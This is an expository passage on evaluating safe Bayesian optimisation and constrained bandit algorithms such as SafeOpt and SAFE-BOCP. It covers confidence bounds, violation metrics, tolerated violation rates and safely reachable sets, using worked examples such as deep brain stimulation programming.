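# Evaluating safe optimisation and bandit algorithms: regret, safety violations and exploration before the first unsafe choice

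## Optimising an unknown function without crossing a safety threshold

Safe optimisation means searching for a system's best setting by trial and error when some settings are dangerous and nobody knows beforehand which ones. An algorithm tries a setting, receives a noisy measurement of how well it worked, and uses all its measurements to choose the next one to try. It must never try a setting whose true value is below a fixed safety threshold. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) formulated the problem this way in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and proposed an algorithm for it, SafeOpt. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) still describe SafeOpt as arguably the most popular method of its kind in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*.

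### The problem, in one patient

Deep brain stimulation treats tremor by passing current through electrodes implanted in the brain. The best voltage, and the best contact on the electrode to carry the current, differ from patient to patient. In *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022) used a safe optimisation algorithm to choose both for seven patients. The electrode had four contacts, and the voltage could go up to 5 V in steps of 0.2 V, giving around a hundred possible settings. At each setting tested, a smartwatch scored the tremor, and the patient rated side effects such as tingling or muscle contractions from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The algorithm was meant to avoid any setting that would be rated 3. It began at 1 V on each contact and could test at most 30 settings, to avoid tiring the patient;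 it settled after 17.7 on average. Caution is needed because slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, as *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* points out, and sensitivity varies between patients.

Each combination of contact and voltage is a decision, written x, from a finite set D. An unknown function f gives every decision its true value. In round t the algorithm picks a decision x_t and observes y_t = f(x_t) + n_t, where n_t is noise, since the same patient's tremor score varies between trials at the same setting. A decision is safe if f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold, and the algorithm must keep f(x_t) ≥ h in every round. It begins with a safe starting set S0 of decisions already known to be safe (here 1 V on each contact), because otherwise the first trial could be unsafe. The horizon T is the maximum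 number of rounds in a run, here 30.

In the original formulation, a single function f measures both how good and how safe a decision is. This does not suit every problem. A robot controller, for example, can follow its path closely and still overshoot dangerously. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore uses separate functions for performance and safety. The brain stimulation study also separates them, but it minimises a score and keeps the side-effect rating below 3. Defining the safety function as 3 minus the rating, with h = 1, turns this upper limit into the usual lower limit. The examples below use one function for both purposes.

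In a multi-armed bandit problem, the aim is to maximise the total reward, the sum of f(x_t) over all rounds, whereas in pure optimisation only the decision recommended at the end counts. Suppose one run of five rounds tries decisions worth 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and another tries decisions worth 2, 3, 9, 4 and 2. The first run is better for the bandit problem, with a total of 30 against 20, but the second is better for pure optimisation because it found a decision worth 9. The best decision in a run is always at least as good as the run's average. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use this to turn a bound on average loss into a bound on how far the best decision found is from the optimum.

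Programming a stimulator is mostly an optimisation problem, because the patient will live with the final setting far longer than with any of the trial settings. Sui and colleagues also state their goal as optimisation. But a good recommendation in round 30 does not undo a seizure in round 3, so every round matters for safety even when only the last one matters for reward.

### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

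Measurements can only inform us about an untried decision if similar decisions give similar results. The usual way to model this similarity is a Gaussian process, which starts as a broad probability distribution over functions. Each measurement shifts probability towards functions that pass near it. The updated distribution gives a best guess for the value of f at every decision (the posterior mean) and the spread around that guess (the posterior standard deviation), which is small near measurements and large far from them. How far a measurement's influence extends depends on the kernel k(x, x′), the assumed covariance between the values of f at decisions x and x′.

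With a prior mean of zero, the posterior after t measurements is

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here y is the list of measurements, k_t(x) the list of covariances between x and each decision already tried, K_t the table of covariances among the tried decisions, λ the noise variance and I the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is the prior variance at x minus the reduction in uncertainty due to the measurements.

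This made-up example applies the formulas to one contact and one measurement. The dial runs from 1 V to 5 V in steps of 0.2 V, the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the noise variance is 0.1 and the threshold is h = −0.5. The only setting known to be safe is 1 V, and a trial there returns 1.1. The last column below gives μ ± 2σ.

| Setting | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Interval μ ± 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
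| 1.0 V | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 to 1.60 |
| 1.2 V | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.27 to 1.69 |
| 1.6 V | 0.84 | 0.60 | −0.37 to 2.04 |
| 2.2 V | 0.49 | 0.89 | −1.28 to 2.26 |
| 4.0 V | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 to 2.01 |

By 4 V the measurement provides almost no information. In general the interval is μ ± β^(1/2)σ, and its ends are the lower and upper confidence bounds, ℓ(x) and u(x). A larger multiplier β^(1/2) makes the algorithm more cautious. With the multiplier at 2, as in the table, the whole interval for 1.6 V lies above the threshold, but raising it to 3 lowers the bottom of the interval to −0.98, so the setting no longer looks safe even though the data are the same.

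The right β depends on what one assumes about f. If f is a random draw from the Gaussian process, Srinivas and colleagues prove that β_t = 2 log(|D|t²π²/6δ) is enough for all the intervals, across every decision and round, to contain the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 decisions and δ = 0.1, the multiplier √β_t is 3.8 in round 1 and 5.3 in round 30. It has to grow because the guarantee covers all rounds together and fails if even one interval misses the true value.

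The safety theory usually treats f as fixed instead, and limits its RKHS norm (the norm of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space), which measures how rough f is relative to the chosen kernel. For a function whose squared norm is at most B, Srinivas and colleagues give β_t = 2B + 300γ_t log³(t/δ), where γ_t measures the most that t observations could reveal about f. Sui and colleagues use this formula for SafeOpt, but it is very cautious. In the one-contact example, it makes the multiplier at least 66 in the first round, so the interval around the one setting already measured is about ±20, even though the function's prior standard deviation is 1. Newer formulas are much tighter. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) recommends one that gives a multiplier of roughly 3 plus the norm of f after that single measurement, but someone still has to supply a bound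 on the norm.

Many SafeOpt-type algorithms also assume a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steeply f can change: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the two decisions. This lets them infer from one measurement that nearby decisions are safe. The lower bound at 1 V is 0.40, so if L is 3 per volt, the value at 1.2 V is at least 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, which is safe. The value at 1.4 V could be as low as −0.80, so that voltage is not yet certified. With L set to 1 per volt, the same measurement certifies everything up to 1.8 V. A smaller L expands the certified range faster, but it can lead to a violation if f is steeper than assumed. For example, if f is actually 1.0 at 1 V and falls by 2 per volt, its value at 1.8 V is −0.6, which violates the threshold.

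### GP-UCB, Safe-UCB and SafeOpt

Experiments on safe optimisation repeatedly use three algorithms. All three update a Gaussian process after each measurement, but they differ in which decisions they are allowed to try and how they rank them.

GP-UCB, which Srinivas and colleagues analysed, tries the decision with the highest upper confidence bound, wherever it lies:

x_t = the x in D that maximises μ_{t−1}(x) + β_t^(1/2)σ_{t−1}(x)

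GP-UCB explores and exploits at once, because a decision can score well through either a high mean or a large uncertainty. It does not account for the safety threshold. In the example, it jumps from 1 V to 2.2 V, where the upper bound peaks at 2.26, even though the value there could be as low as −1.28. Safety experiments use GP-UCB as a baseline to show what happens without precautions.

Safe-UCB applies the same formula but maximises only over the certified set S_t, the decisions the algorithm currently classes as safe. With L = 3, S_t is {1.0 V, 1.2 V}, and the algorithm tries 1.2 V. Sui and colleagues introduced Safe-UCB as a heuristic for comparison.

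SafeOpt restricts itself to the certified set too, but it ranks decisions differently. The general pattern of safe methods, as *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes it, is to determine the safe set, optimise some criterion inside it and then query the chosen point. SafeOpt fills in the pattern like this:

1. Update the bounds ℓ_t and u_t. The algorithm intersects each new interval with the old one, so bounds only ever tighten and the certified set never shrinks.
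2. Certify every decision x′ for which some already certified x satisfies ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Collect the possible maximisers: certified decisions whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the certified set. Any of these could still be the best.
4. Collect the possible expanders: certified decisions x for which u_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one uncertified x′. If the true value at x were as high as its upper bound, learning so would certify something new.
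5. Among all possible maximisers and expanders, try the decision with the widest interval, u_t(x) − ℓ_t(x).

SafeOpt also picks 1.2 V in the first round of the example, but the two methods diverge later. Suppose that after some rounds the best certified setting is 1.4 V, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.3, while 1.8 V, at the edge of the certified set, has an interval from −0.4 to 0.6, and the algorithm has already estimated the other certified settings precisely. Safe-UCB tries 1.4 V because its upper bound is higher, and it will keep choosing 1.4 V as long as that remains true. SafeOpt tries 1.8 V, even though its upper bound of 0.6 is below 1.4 V's lower bound of 0.9 and so it cannot be the best setting, because it is a possible expander and has the wider interval (1.0 against 0.4). A true value of 0.6 at 1.8 V would certify 2.0 V. If a much better setting exists at 3 V, SafeOpt has begun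 to explore towards it and Safe-UCB has not. In some of their simulations, Sui and colleagues saw Safe-UCB get stuck at a local optimum in this way because it did not explore low-value decisions at the boundary, just above the threshold.

Practitioners often modify step 2. Sarikhani and colleagues dropped L and certified a setting whenever its own confidence interval cleared the safety limit. This version expands more aggressively, so they added a restriction by hand. In tests of single contacts, the voltage limit could rise by at most 1 V if the patient had reported no side effects on that contact, by at most 0.5 V after a mild side effect, and not at all after a moderate or severe one. This restriction makes good clinical sense, but it is not part of the mathematical guarantee.

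### What the theory guarantees

The theorem for SafeOpt has two halves, and its later relatives follow the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold:

- every decision tried is safe, f(x_t) ≥ h for all t;
- from some round t* onwards, the decision that the algorithm would recommend (the certified one with the highest lower bound) is within ε of the best value in the safely reachable set.

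The safely reachable set is roughly the set of decisions that one could prove safe, step by step from S0, by measuring f to within ε. If the best setting is 4 V but unsafe voltages separate it from S0, the theorem does not cover it.

The failure probability δ applies to a whole run. With δ = 0.1, up to one run in ten may contain a violation, and the theorem does not limit how many violations such a run contains. The probability is over the noise alone. As Fiedler and colleagues stress, f is fixed, so the one-in-ten limit should hold separately for every function that meets the assumptions. If f were instead drawn at random from the Gaussian process, the probability would also be over functions, and the average violation rate could be low even if violations were frequent on a few of them. Neither assumption about f implies the other. Srinivas and colleagues note that a function drawn from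 the process almost surely has an infinite RKHS norm, at least on the continuous domains they have in mind.

As for speed, the theorem gives little practical comfort. It defines t* as the first round at which

t*/(β_{t*}γ_{t*}) ≥ C(|R| + 1)/ε²

where |R| is the size of the reachable set computed as if measurements were exact, and C = 8/log(1 + 1/λ). For 50 reachable decisions, ε = 0.1 and noise variance 0.1, the right-hand side is about 17,000. SafeOpt's own β and γ both keep growing with t, and with the kernel of the one-contact example the inequality first holds only after more than ten trillion rounds. The patients had 30. Whatever SafeOpt achieves within a realistic horizon has to come from experiments.

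The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The starting set S0 is not empty, and everything in it really is safe.
- The function f changes no faster than L allows, and the user knows a valid L.
- The RKHS norm of f, for the very kernel the algorithm uses, is no larger than a bound that the user also knows. On a finite set of decisions with a sufficiently flexible kernel every function has some finite norm, so the hard part is knowing how large it is.
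- The noise averages to zero whatever has happened before, and it is bounded. Later versions, such as that of Berkenkamp and colleagues, allow sub-Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are no more common than a normal distribution's. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) adds that the standard intervals also presuppose noise of the same kind at every decision.
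- The user computes β from the formula and does not pick a convenient constant.
- Trying a decision leaves the function as it was, so a bad setting in one round does not change what the others are worth.

Some of these are hard to verify in practice, the norm bound above all.

### Three ways to fail

The most obvious failure is trying an unsafe decision. SafeOpt relies mainly on β to prevent this, but the formulas for β are so cautious that programmers commonly fix the multiplier at 2, 3 or 4 instead. Fiedler and colleagues fixed it at 2 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times from random safe starting points, on a generated function that met the other assumptions. In 2,862 of the runs, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe decision. Lowering β is much less serious in ordinary optimisation, where it risks only a slower search. Srinivas and colleagues divided β by 5 in their GP-UCB experiments because this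 improved the results.

An algorithm can also be safe but too slow to help a patient, for example if it needs 200 trials to reach a good setting and the patient will sit through only 30.

SafeOpt may instead never leave its starting point. With the original formula for β, the intervals in the one-contact example are so wide that, after the first measurement, SafeOpt cannot certify any voltage beyond 1 V as safe, so it tries 1 V again. Fiedler and colleagues warn that conservative bounds can block exploration completely.

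Any single number will miss at least one of these failures. If the measure is the number of violations, an algorithm that repeats 1 V for thirty rounds gets a perfect score. If it is the best value found, GP-UCB can score highest even when it gets there by trying settings that would have hurt the patient. The size of the certified set is also inadequate by itself, because the set grows faster when L or β is set too low, which is also how unsafe decisions get certified. Raising β makes violations rarer but expansion slower, so an experimenter who reports only one of these effects can make almost any algorithm look good by choosing β accordingly.

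## What counts as a violation and how violations are counted

Each measurement in a run is a true value plus noise, so the number of violations depends on whether one compares the true value or the measurement with the threshold. Sui and colleagues require f(x_t) ≥ h, a condition on the true value. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, write the constraint as y(x) ≥ h, a condition on the noisy measurement. Their study compares SafeOpt and related methods with evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and produce new ones by recombination and random mutation.

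Whether violations are counted by true or observed values matters a great deal near the threshold. Suppose a decision's true value is 0.1 above the threshold and the measurement noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 16% of measurements will then fall below the threshold. If a run tries this decision 30 times, about five measurements will look unsafe, and the chance that none does is under 1%. Counting by observed values will therefore almost certainly record violations in a run that had none. It can also miss real violations, because a decision 0.1 below the threshold gives a safe-looking measurement 16% of the time.

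Whether to count violations by true or observed values depends on where the noise comes from. If a smartwatch misreads a tremor, the error doesn't harm the patient, so only the true value matters. But if the same voltage causes tingling one day and a muscle contraction the next, the patient experiences that variation, and a setting that is safe on average can still hurt them. In a simulation, the experimenter knows f and can count true violations exactly, whereas a trial on a patient or a machine yields only measurements. The formulas below use true values, and replacing f(x_t) with y_t gives the observed version of each.

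### Single rounds and running totals

The margin of a decision x is f(x) − h, and a decision is a violation if its margin is negative. If three rounds have margins of +1, +1 and −1, their total is +1, so the run meets a constraint on the total margin even though one of its three decisions was unsafe.

For some resources, the total is what matters. *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints* (2022) gives the example of energy use in wireless communication, where a transmitter can make up for high use at one moment by using less later. Less pain later, however, does not cancel earlier pain. Guo, Zhu and Liu (2022), in *Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints*, illustrate the problem with totals using 1,000 decisions that alternate between one unit inside the limit and one unit outside it. The running total never shows a violation,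 although 500 of the decisions are unsafe. They therefore replace each signed value with a shortfall, max(0, h − f(x_t)) in the notation used here, and add up the shortfalls. A safe decision contributes zero however large its margin, so it cannot cancel an unsafe one.

Papers use "hard" and "soft" inconsistently. A "hard" constraint usually means one that has to hold in every round. But Hikima (2023), in *Multi-point Feedback of Bandit Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints*, uses "cumulative hard constraint violation" for the summed shortfall, while *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) puts the same sum under "soft constraints". Algorithms of this kind are usually proven to keep the sum growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average shortfall tends to zero. This guarantee is weak for anyone harmed by the violations, because the total can keep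 growing. A sum that grows like √T could be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, in which case the average shortfall falls from 0.1 to 0.01 while the total harm grows tenfold.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, call a constraint stage-wise if it applies to each round separately, as SafeOpt's does, and history-dependent if it applies to an accumulated quantity. They also distinguish stage-wise constraints that hold with high probability from those that hold only in expectation. The two can differ when an algorithm chooses its decisions at random. If it chooses with equal probability between a decision with a margin of +1 and one with a margin of −1, the expected margin is zero, which meets the constraint in expectation, but on average half of the rounds are unsafe. Pacchiano and colleagues study the weaker, in-expectation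 constraint because, in their view, high-probability constraints often lead to overly conservative strategies.

### Safety relative to a baseline

So far h has been a fixed number. In many applications, though, "safe" means not much worse than what people were doing before. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants a bandit algorithm to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. Let r_s be the expected reward in round s, r_0 the expected reward of the current website, and c the tolerated loss, here 0.1. The constraint is

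r_1 + … + r_t ≥ (1 − c)·t·r_0 for every t up to T.

The company's budget is the left side minus the right side. If the current website earns 0.5 per round, each round spent on it adds 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 to the budget, and each trial of a version that earns only 0.2 subtracts 0.25. Five rounds on the current website therefore offset one trial of the poor version. The constraint applies after every round, so the company cannot let the budget go negative and make up the shortfall later.

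Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, require r_t ≥ (1 − c)·r_b in each round, where r_b is the baseline's expected reward in that round. The version that earns 0.2 is now forbidden however much credit the company has built up, because 0.2 is less than 0.45. In a clinical trial, one of their examples, the cumulative rule could let good results in earlier patients offset harm to a later one. The stage-wise rule prevents this. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the stage-wise rule too. If the baseline never changes, the rule is an absolute threshold at h = (1 − c)·r_b. If the baseline's choice varies from round to round, as *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) allows in the cumulative setting, a stage-wise threshold changes too.

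The difference between true and observed values also affects totals, where it is larger because noise accumulates. Suppose the company never experiments, each round's revenue has a standard deviation of 1, and the revenue received has to stay above 90% of the expected revenue. After 100 rounds the company expects 50 and needs 45, but the total has a standard deviation of 10, so there is a 31% chance that it falls short. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an algorithm can be conservative in expected reward and still do quite poorly in practice, and that allowing for the randomness would require extra slack of order √t. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) places the constraint on rewards received, but assumes that the default option gives a known constant reward, so falling back on it always adds to the budget.

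### Formulas, and two runs that change places

As an example, runs A and B each last ten rounds. In run A, six decisions are 0.5 above the threshold and four are 0.1 below it. In run B, nine decisions are 0.5 above the threshold and one is 2.0 below it. In the formulas, 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation count N | Σ 1{f(x_t) < h} | 4 | 1 |
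| Violation rate per round | N/T | 40% | 10% |
| Any violation | 1{N ≥ 1} | 1 | 1 |
| Summed shortfall | Σ max(0, h − f(x_t)) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Largest shortfall | max over t of max(0, h − f(x_t)) | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Signed total | Σ (f(x_t) − h) | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Run B has a quarter as many violations as run A, but five times the summed shortfall and twenty times the largest shortfall. The signed total is nearly the same for both runs and makes both look comfortably safe. Averaging the "any violation" row over many runs gives the share of runs with at least one violation, which matches SafeOpt's guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues report this kind of figure when they count unsafe SafeOpt runs.

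The best measure depends on how the harm builds up. If every violation does about the same harm, such as breaking one test piece, the count is enough. The summed shortfall suits harm that accumulates with dose, and the largest shortfall suits harm that comes from one extreme event. These two shortfalls can rank runs differently. Thirty violations of 0.1 add up to 3.0, which is more than run B's total, although each is much smaller than the shortfall from run B's single bad decision. Both measures depend on the units of f, so averaging them over different test functions makes sense only after rescaling.

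A study must set a few conventions before counting violations. In the formulas above, an unsafe decision tried twice counts twice, and T is the number of rounds actually played, which matters if a violation can end the run. With several safety functions, the simplest rule is to count a round once if it violates any of them. For shortfalls, *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* adds up the violations of each constraint separately and reports the largest sum, so a run that exceeds two limits by 3 units each scores 3, the same as a run that exceeds only one limit by 3.

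Repeating safe decisions lowers the violation rate per round. Suppose an algorithm spends 60 of 100 rounds on a setting from its safe starting set and commits 10 violations in the other 40. Its violation rate is 10%, but 25% of its trials outside the starting set are unsafe. The rate among those trials is therefore worth reporting too.

Kim and colleagues list other measures used in published studies, including the proportion of a population that survives when unsafe individuals drop out. They also list the sensitivity and specificity of the evaluations, which describe how well an algorithm tells safe points from unsafe ones.

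### One round and a whole run

If each round is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, then all 100 rounds of a run are safe with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The algorithm therefore makes at least one unsafe choice in about 63% of its 100-round runs. For a 90% chance of a run with no unsafe choices, the failure probability would have to be about 0.1% per round.

In practice the rounds are not independent, because the same Gaussian process, with a kernel that may be unsuitable, guides them all. We can therefore infer very little about whole runs from the safety rate of a single round. Suppose each run has 100 rounds. If every run contains exactly one violation, in a random round, then each round is 99% safe but no run is free of violations. If instead one run in a hundred consists entirely of violations and the rest have none, each round is still 99% safe, but 99%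 of runs are free of violations. SafeOpt's theorem avoids this problem because its δ bounds the probability of any violation during the whole run.

### A tolerated violation rate

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) fixes a tolerated violation rate α instead of requiring every round to be safe. Its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, guarantees N/T ≤ α if safety measurements are free of noise, and guarantees the same bound with probability at least 1 − δ if they are noisy. Setting α = 0 in the noisy case gives the kind of guarantee SafeOpt provides, which SAFE-BOCP cannot offer. However, SAFE-BOCP does not need SafeOpt's norm bound or any other assumption about the shape of the safety function.

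The method builds on online conformal prediction, a technique that widens or narrows a model's uncertainty intervals according to how often the model has recently been wrong. SAFE-BOCP keeps a running counter e of excess violations and updates it after each round:

e_{t+1} = e_t + η(err_t − a)

In this update, err_t is 1 if the decision was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, and η is a step size. The internal target a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − e_1)/η)/(T − 1) is set slightly below α. The counter e determines how cautious the algorithm is in the next round. If e is 0.9, the algorithm uses 90% confidence intervals to certify decisions. If e reaches 1, the intervals become infinitely wide and only the safe starting set remains. If e is zero or negative, the intervals have no width, and the algorithm certifies every decision whose posterior mean reaches the threshold.

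With α = 0.3, T = 50, η = 2 and a counter that starts at zero, a is about 0.28. One unsafe decision raises the counter to 1.45 and sends the algorithm back to the starting set. One safe round there lowers the counter to 0.90, and the algorithm may explore again with 90% intervals. The main step in the proof is that violations cannot continue once the counter has reached 1, as long as the starting set is safe. At most 15 of the 50 decisions can therefore be unsafe.

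The guarantee still allows several unsafe choices in a row. After 20 safe rounds the counter stands at about −11, so the algorithm could make nine consecutive unsafe choices before the rule stopped it. The proof also does not cover very low tolerated rates in short runs, because it requires that a is not negative. Otherwise safe rounds would push the counter up. With η = 2 and a counter that starts at zero, αT must be at least 1.5, so for 30 trials on a patient the tolerated rate α must be at least 5%.

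When measurements are noisy, the algorithm cannot be certain whether a decision was safe. SAFE-BOCP therefore counts a decision as unsafe unless its measurement exceeds the threshold by a fixed margin, which is about 2.6 standard deviations for a run of 25 rounds with δ = 0.1 and normal noise. The decision from the start of this section, 0.1 above the threshold and measured with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1, would be counted as unsafe about 95% of the time. The algorithm therefore greatly overestimates the violation rate for decisions near the threshold and returns to its starting set more often than necessary.

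Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on a one-dimensional problem, averaging the results of 1,000 runs with randomly drawn objective functions and one fixed safety function. In one noise-free test, they gave both algorithms a kernel whose length scale was three times too long, so both treated the functions as much smoother than they were. With a violation limit of 30% (α = 0.3) and 50 rounds, SafeOpt's violation rate was above the limit for a substantial part of the run, while SAFE-BOCP's stayed within it throughout. SAFE-BOCP's recommendation reached 97.5% of the best safe value by round 20, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt by round 25.

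With the right kernel and a valid norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations in 20 rounds and reached about 83% of the best safe value. SAFE-BOCP, whose 10% limit allowed two violations, reached 84.5%. This is the fairer comparison because both guarantees hold, and it suggests that allowing violations improves performance very little here. The main benefit of SAFE-BOCP is that its guarantee holds even when the model is wrong.

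In the noisy tests with the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met its target only when the noise was large, because its formula for β widens the intervals as noise increases. Two applied problems gave similar results. In film recommendation, a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe. SafeOpt, run with a guessed norm bound of 3, recommended some unsafe films, while SAFE-BOCP kept the unsafe share within each chosen α. In a simulated chemical reactor with noisy safety measurements, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, while SafeOpt met it only at high ones.

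### When nobody observes the baseline

A tolerated violation rate is harder to control when the baseline is unknown. For example, a doctor who gives a patient a new drug never sees how that patient would have fared on the standard one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends SAFE-BOCP to this case with a method called SafeOpt-CPC.

The method trains a predictor on part of the existing data about the standard treatment, then checks it against the rest. It adds a margin to the prediction to get an upper limit U that the true standard outcome exceeds with probability at most ε. A round counts as a potential violation when Y − U + ω < 0, where Y is the outcome under the new treatment and ω is the tolerated loss. It is a true violation if the same expression is negative with the actual standard outcome in place of U.

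Suppose the new drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, the standard drug would have lowered it by 9, and the upper limit is 12. With a tolerance of 1, the method records a potential violation, because 10 − 12 + 1 is negative, even though the patient did better than on the standard drug. The opposite error, a true violation that the method does not record, can happen only if the standard outcome exceeds U. To leave room for such misses, SafeOpt-CPC aims for a stricter rate,

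α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε).

For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.091. The resulting 10% limit on true violations holds only on average, so it is weaker than SAFE-BOCP's noise-free guarantee, which holds in every run. Misses are random, and a single run of 100 patients can contain more than the one miss expected at ε = 0.01.

Avery and colleagues used these values of α and ε in runs of 100 rounds, with ten random seeds per experiment. One set of experiments used a chemical reaction simulator, which can compute what the standard policy would have achieved, so the true violations are known. Another used film ratings, where the aim was to recommend less popular films that users would like about as much as the popular ones. Potential violations stayed below 10%, and only a few of them were true violations. A version with full information about the baseline came closer to the 10% limit because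 it could be less conservative, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation without a safety constraint far exceeded it. A larger tolerance ω led to fewer returns to the standard policy and better final results.

The guarantee fails if the data on the standard treatment come from a different population and the method does not reweight them correctly. In a synthetic test where the population changed partway through the run, ignoring an early change did the most damage. Estimating several unknown baselines also uses up the allowance quickly. With α = 0.05 and four estimated quantities, each with ε = 0.01, α′ is about 0.01. Every return to the standard treatment counts as a safe round, which dilutes the violation rate as described above. A trial could report a 10% rate while a much larger share of the patients who received a new treatment did worse than they would have on the standard treatment.

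### Zero tolerance or a set rate

Kim and colleagues define safe optimisation by irrevocable loss, such as a broken experimental platform or a death. They usually allow either no violations or a small number, and they treat the spinal cord experiments of Sui and colleagues as a case where none is allowed. A percentage limit suits such problems badly, because it makes sense only if the run can continue after each violation without lasting loss. For the brain stimulation patients, α = 0.1 would allow severe side effects in three of 30 trials. The rate also does not reflect severity, so three painful contractions would count the same as three seizures.

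A guarantee of zero violations holds only if its assumptions do. When SafeOpt runs with a guessed norm bound, as it did in the film and reactor experiments, the formal guarantee no longer applies, and the user does not know how many violations to expect. A limit of 10% that holds for any safety function can be more useful than a limit of zero that may not hold. Guo and colleagues note that an algorithm that starts without any known safe decision cannot rule out violations.

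A set rate is therefore reasonable where violations are reversible and similar in size, as with a disappointing film or a slow afternoon on a website. It is much harder to defend in medicine. Avery and colleagues introduce their method with a blood pressure trial, but they warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not sufficient for most high-risk applications, including medical ones. A study could also use both rules. For example, a stimulation study could allow mild tingling in a set share of trials, require that no trial cause a severe side effect, and count the two separately.

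## The safely reachable set

SafeOpt's theorem promises a recommendation close to the best value in the safely reachable set, so judging how well a run explored requires knowing exactly which decisions belong to that set. Sui and colleagues define it with an operator that takes a set S of safe decisions and adds every decision that measurements inside S could prove safe:

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x in D : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ in S}

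The condition takes the true value at x′ and subtracts ε, because noisy measurements can determine that value only to within some error, and L·d(x, x′), because f could fall by that much between x′ and x. If the result is at or above the threshold, x must be safe. When the operator is applied again, the newly added decisions can serve as x′, which may add decisions further away. With finitely many decisions, the set eventually stops growing, and this final set, R̄_ε(S0), is the safely reachable set.

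### Eleven decisions and three reachable sets

Suppose eleven decisions lie one unit apart, the threshold is h = 0 and the run starts from decision 2.

| Decision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value f | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Only decision 10 is unsafe. Neighbouring values never differ by more than 1, so L = 1 is valid. With L = 1 and ε = 0, the set grows in five steps:

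1. Decision 2 has a value of 2.6, which is enough to prove the safety of anything up to 2.6 units away. The set becomes 0–4.
2. Decision 4, with a value of 1.4, adds decision 5.
3. Decision 5, with a value of 1.1, adds decision 6.
4. Decision 6, with a value of 2.0, adds decisions 7 and 8.
5. Decision 8, with a value of 1.9, adds decision 9.

Decision 10 stays outside the safely reachable set. It is one unit from decision 9, two from decision 8 and three from decision 7, and in each case the value is 0.1 too low.

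With ε = 0.25, the first two steps still work, but subtracting ε from the value of decision 5 leaves 1.1 − 0.25 = 0.85. This is too small to cover the distance of 1 to decision 6, so the set stops at 0–5. With L = 2 and ε = 0, decision 2 adds only its neighbours 1 and 3, and decision 3 adds decision 4 (2.2 − 2 = 0.2). Decisions 1 and 4 have values below 2, so they add nothing.

Now take a run that tries decisions 1, 2, 3 and 4 and no others. Its coverage, the share of the reachable set that it has sampled, depends entirely on which set one uses:

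| L | ε | Reachable set | Size | Coverage of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0–9 | 10 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0–5 | 6 | 67% |
| 2 | 0 | 1–4 | 4 | 100% |

A coverage figure is hard to interpret unless the study also states L and ε. If each algorithm is scored against a set computed from its own L, the most cautious algorithm can have the highest coverage. It is fairer to compute one set from the true function, using the smallest valid L, and score every algorithm against it.

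The choice of ε can matter just as much. At ε = 0.10 all ten safe decisions are reachable, but at ε = 0.11 the last four are not, including decision 7, the best one. Reaching anything beyond decision 5 depends on knowing the value of decision 5 accurately. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes 36 trials of decision 5 alone to bring two standard errors down to 0.1, ignoring any help from neighbouring measurements. The brain stimulation patients had 30 trials in total. For a short, noisy run, a set computed with ε = 0 can therefore include decisions that no cautious algorithm would have had time to reach.

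### Why an algorithm cannot certify anything further out

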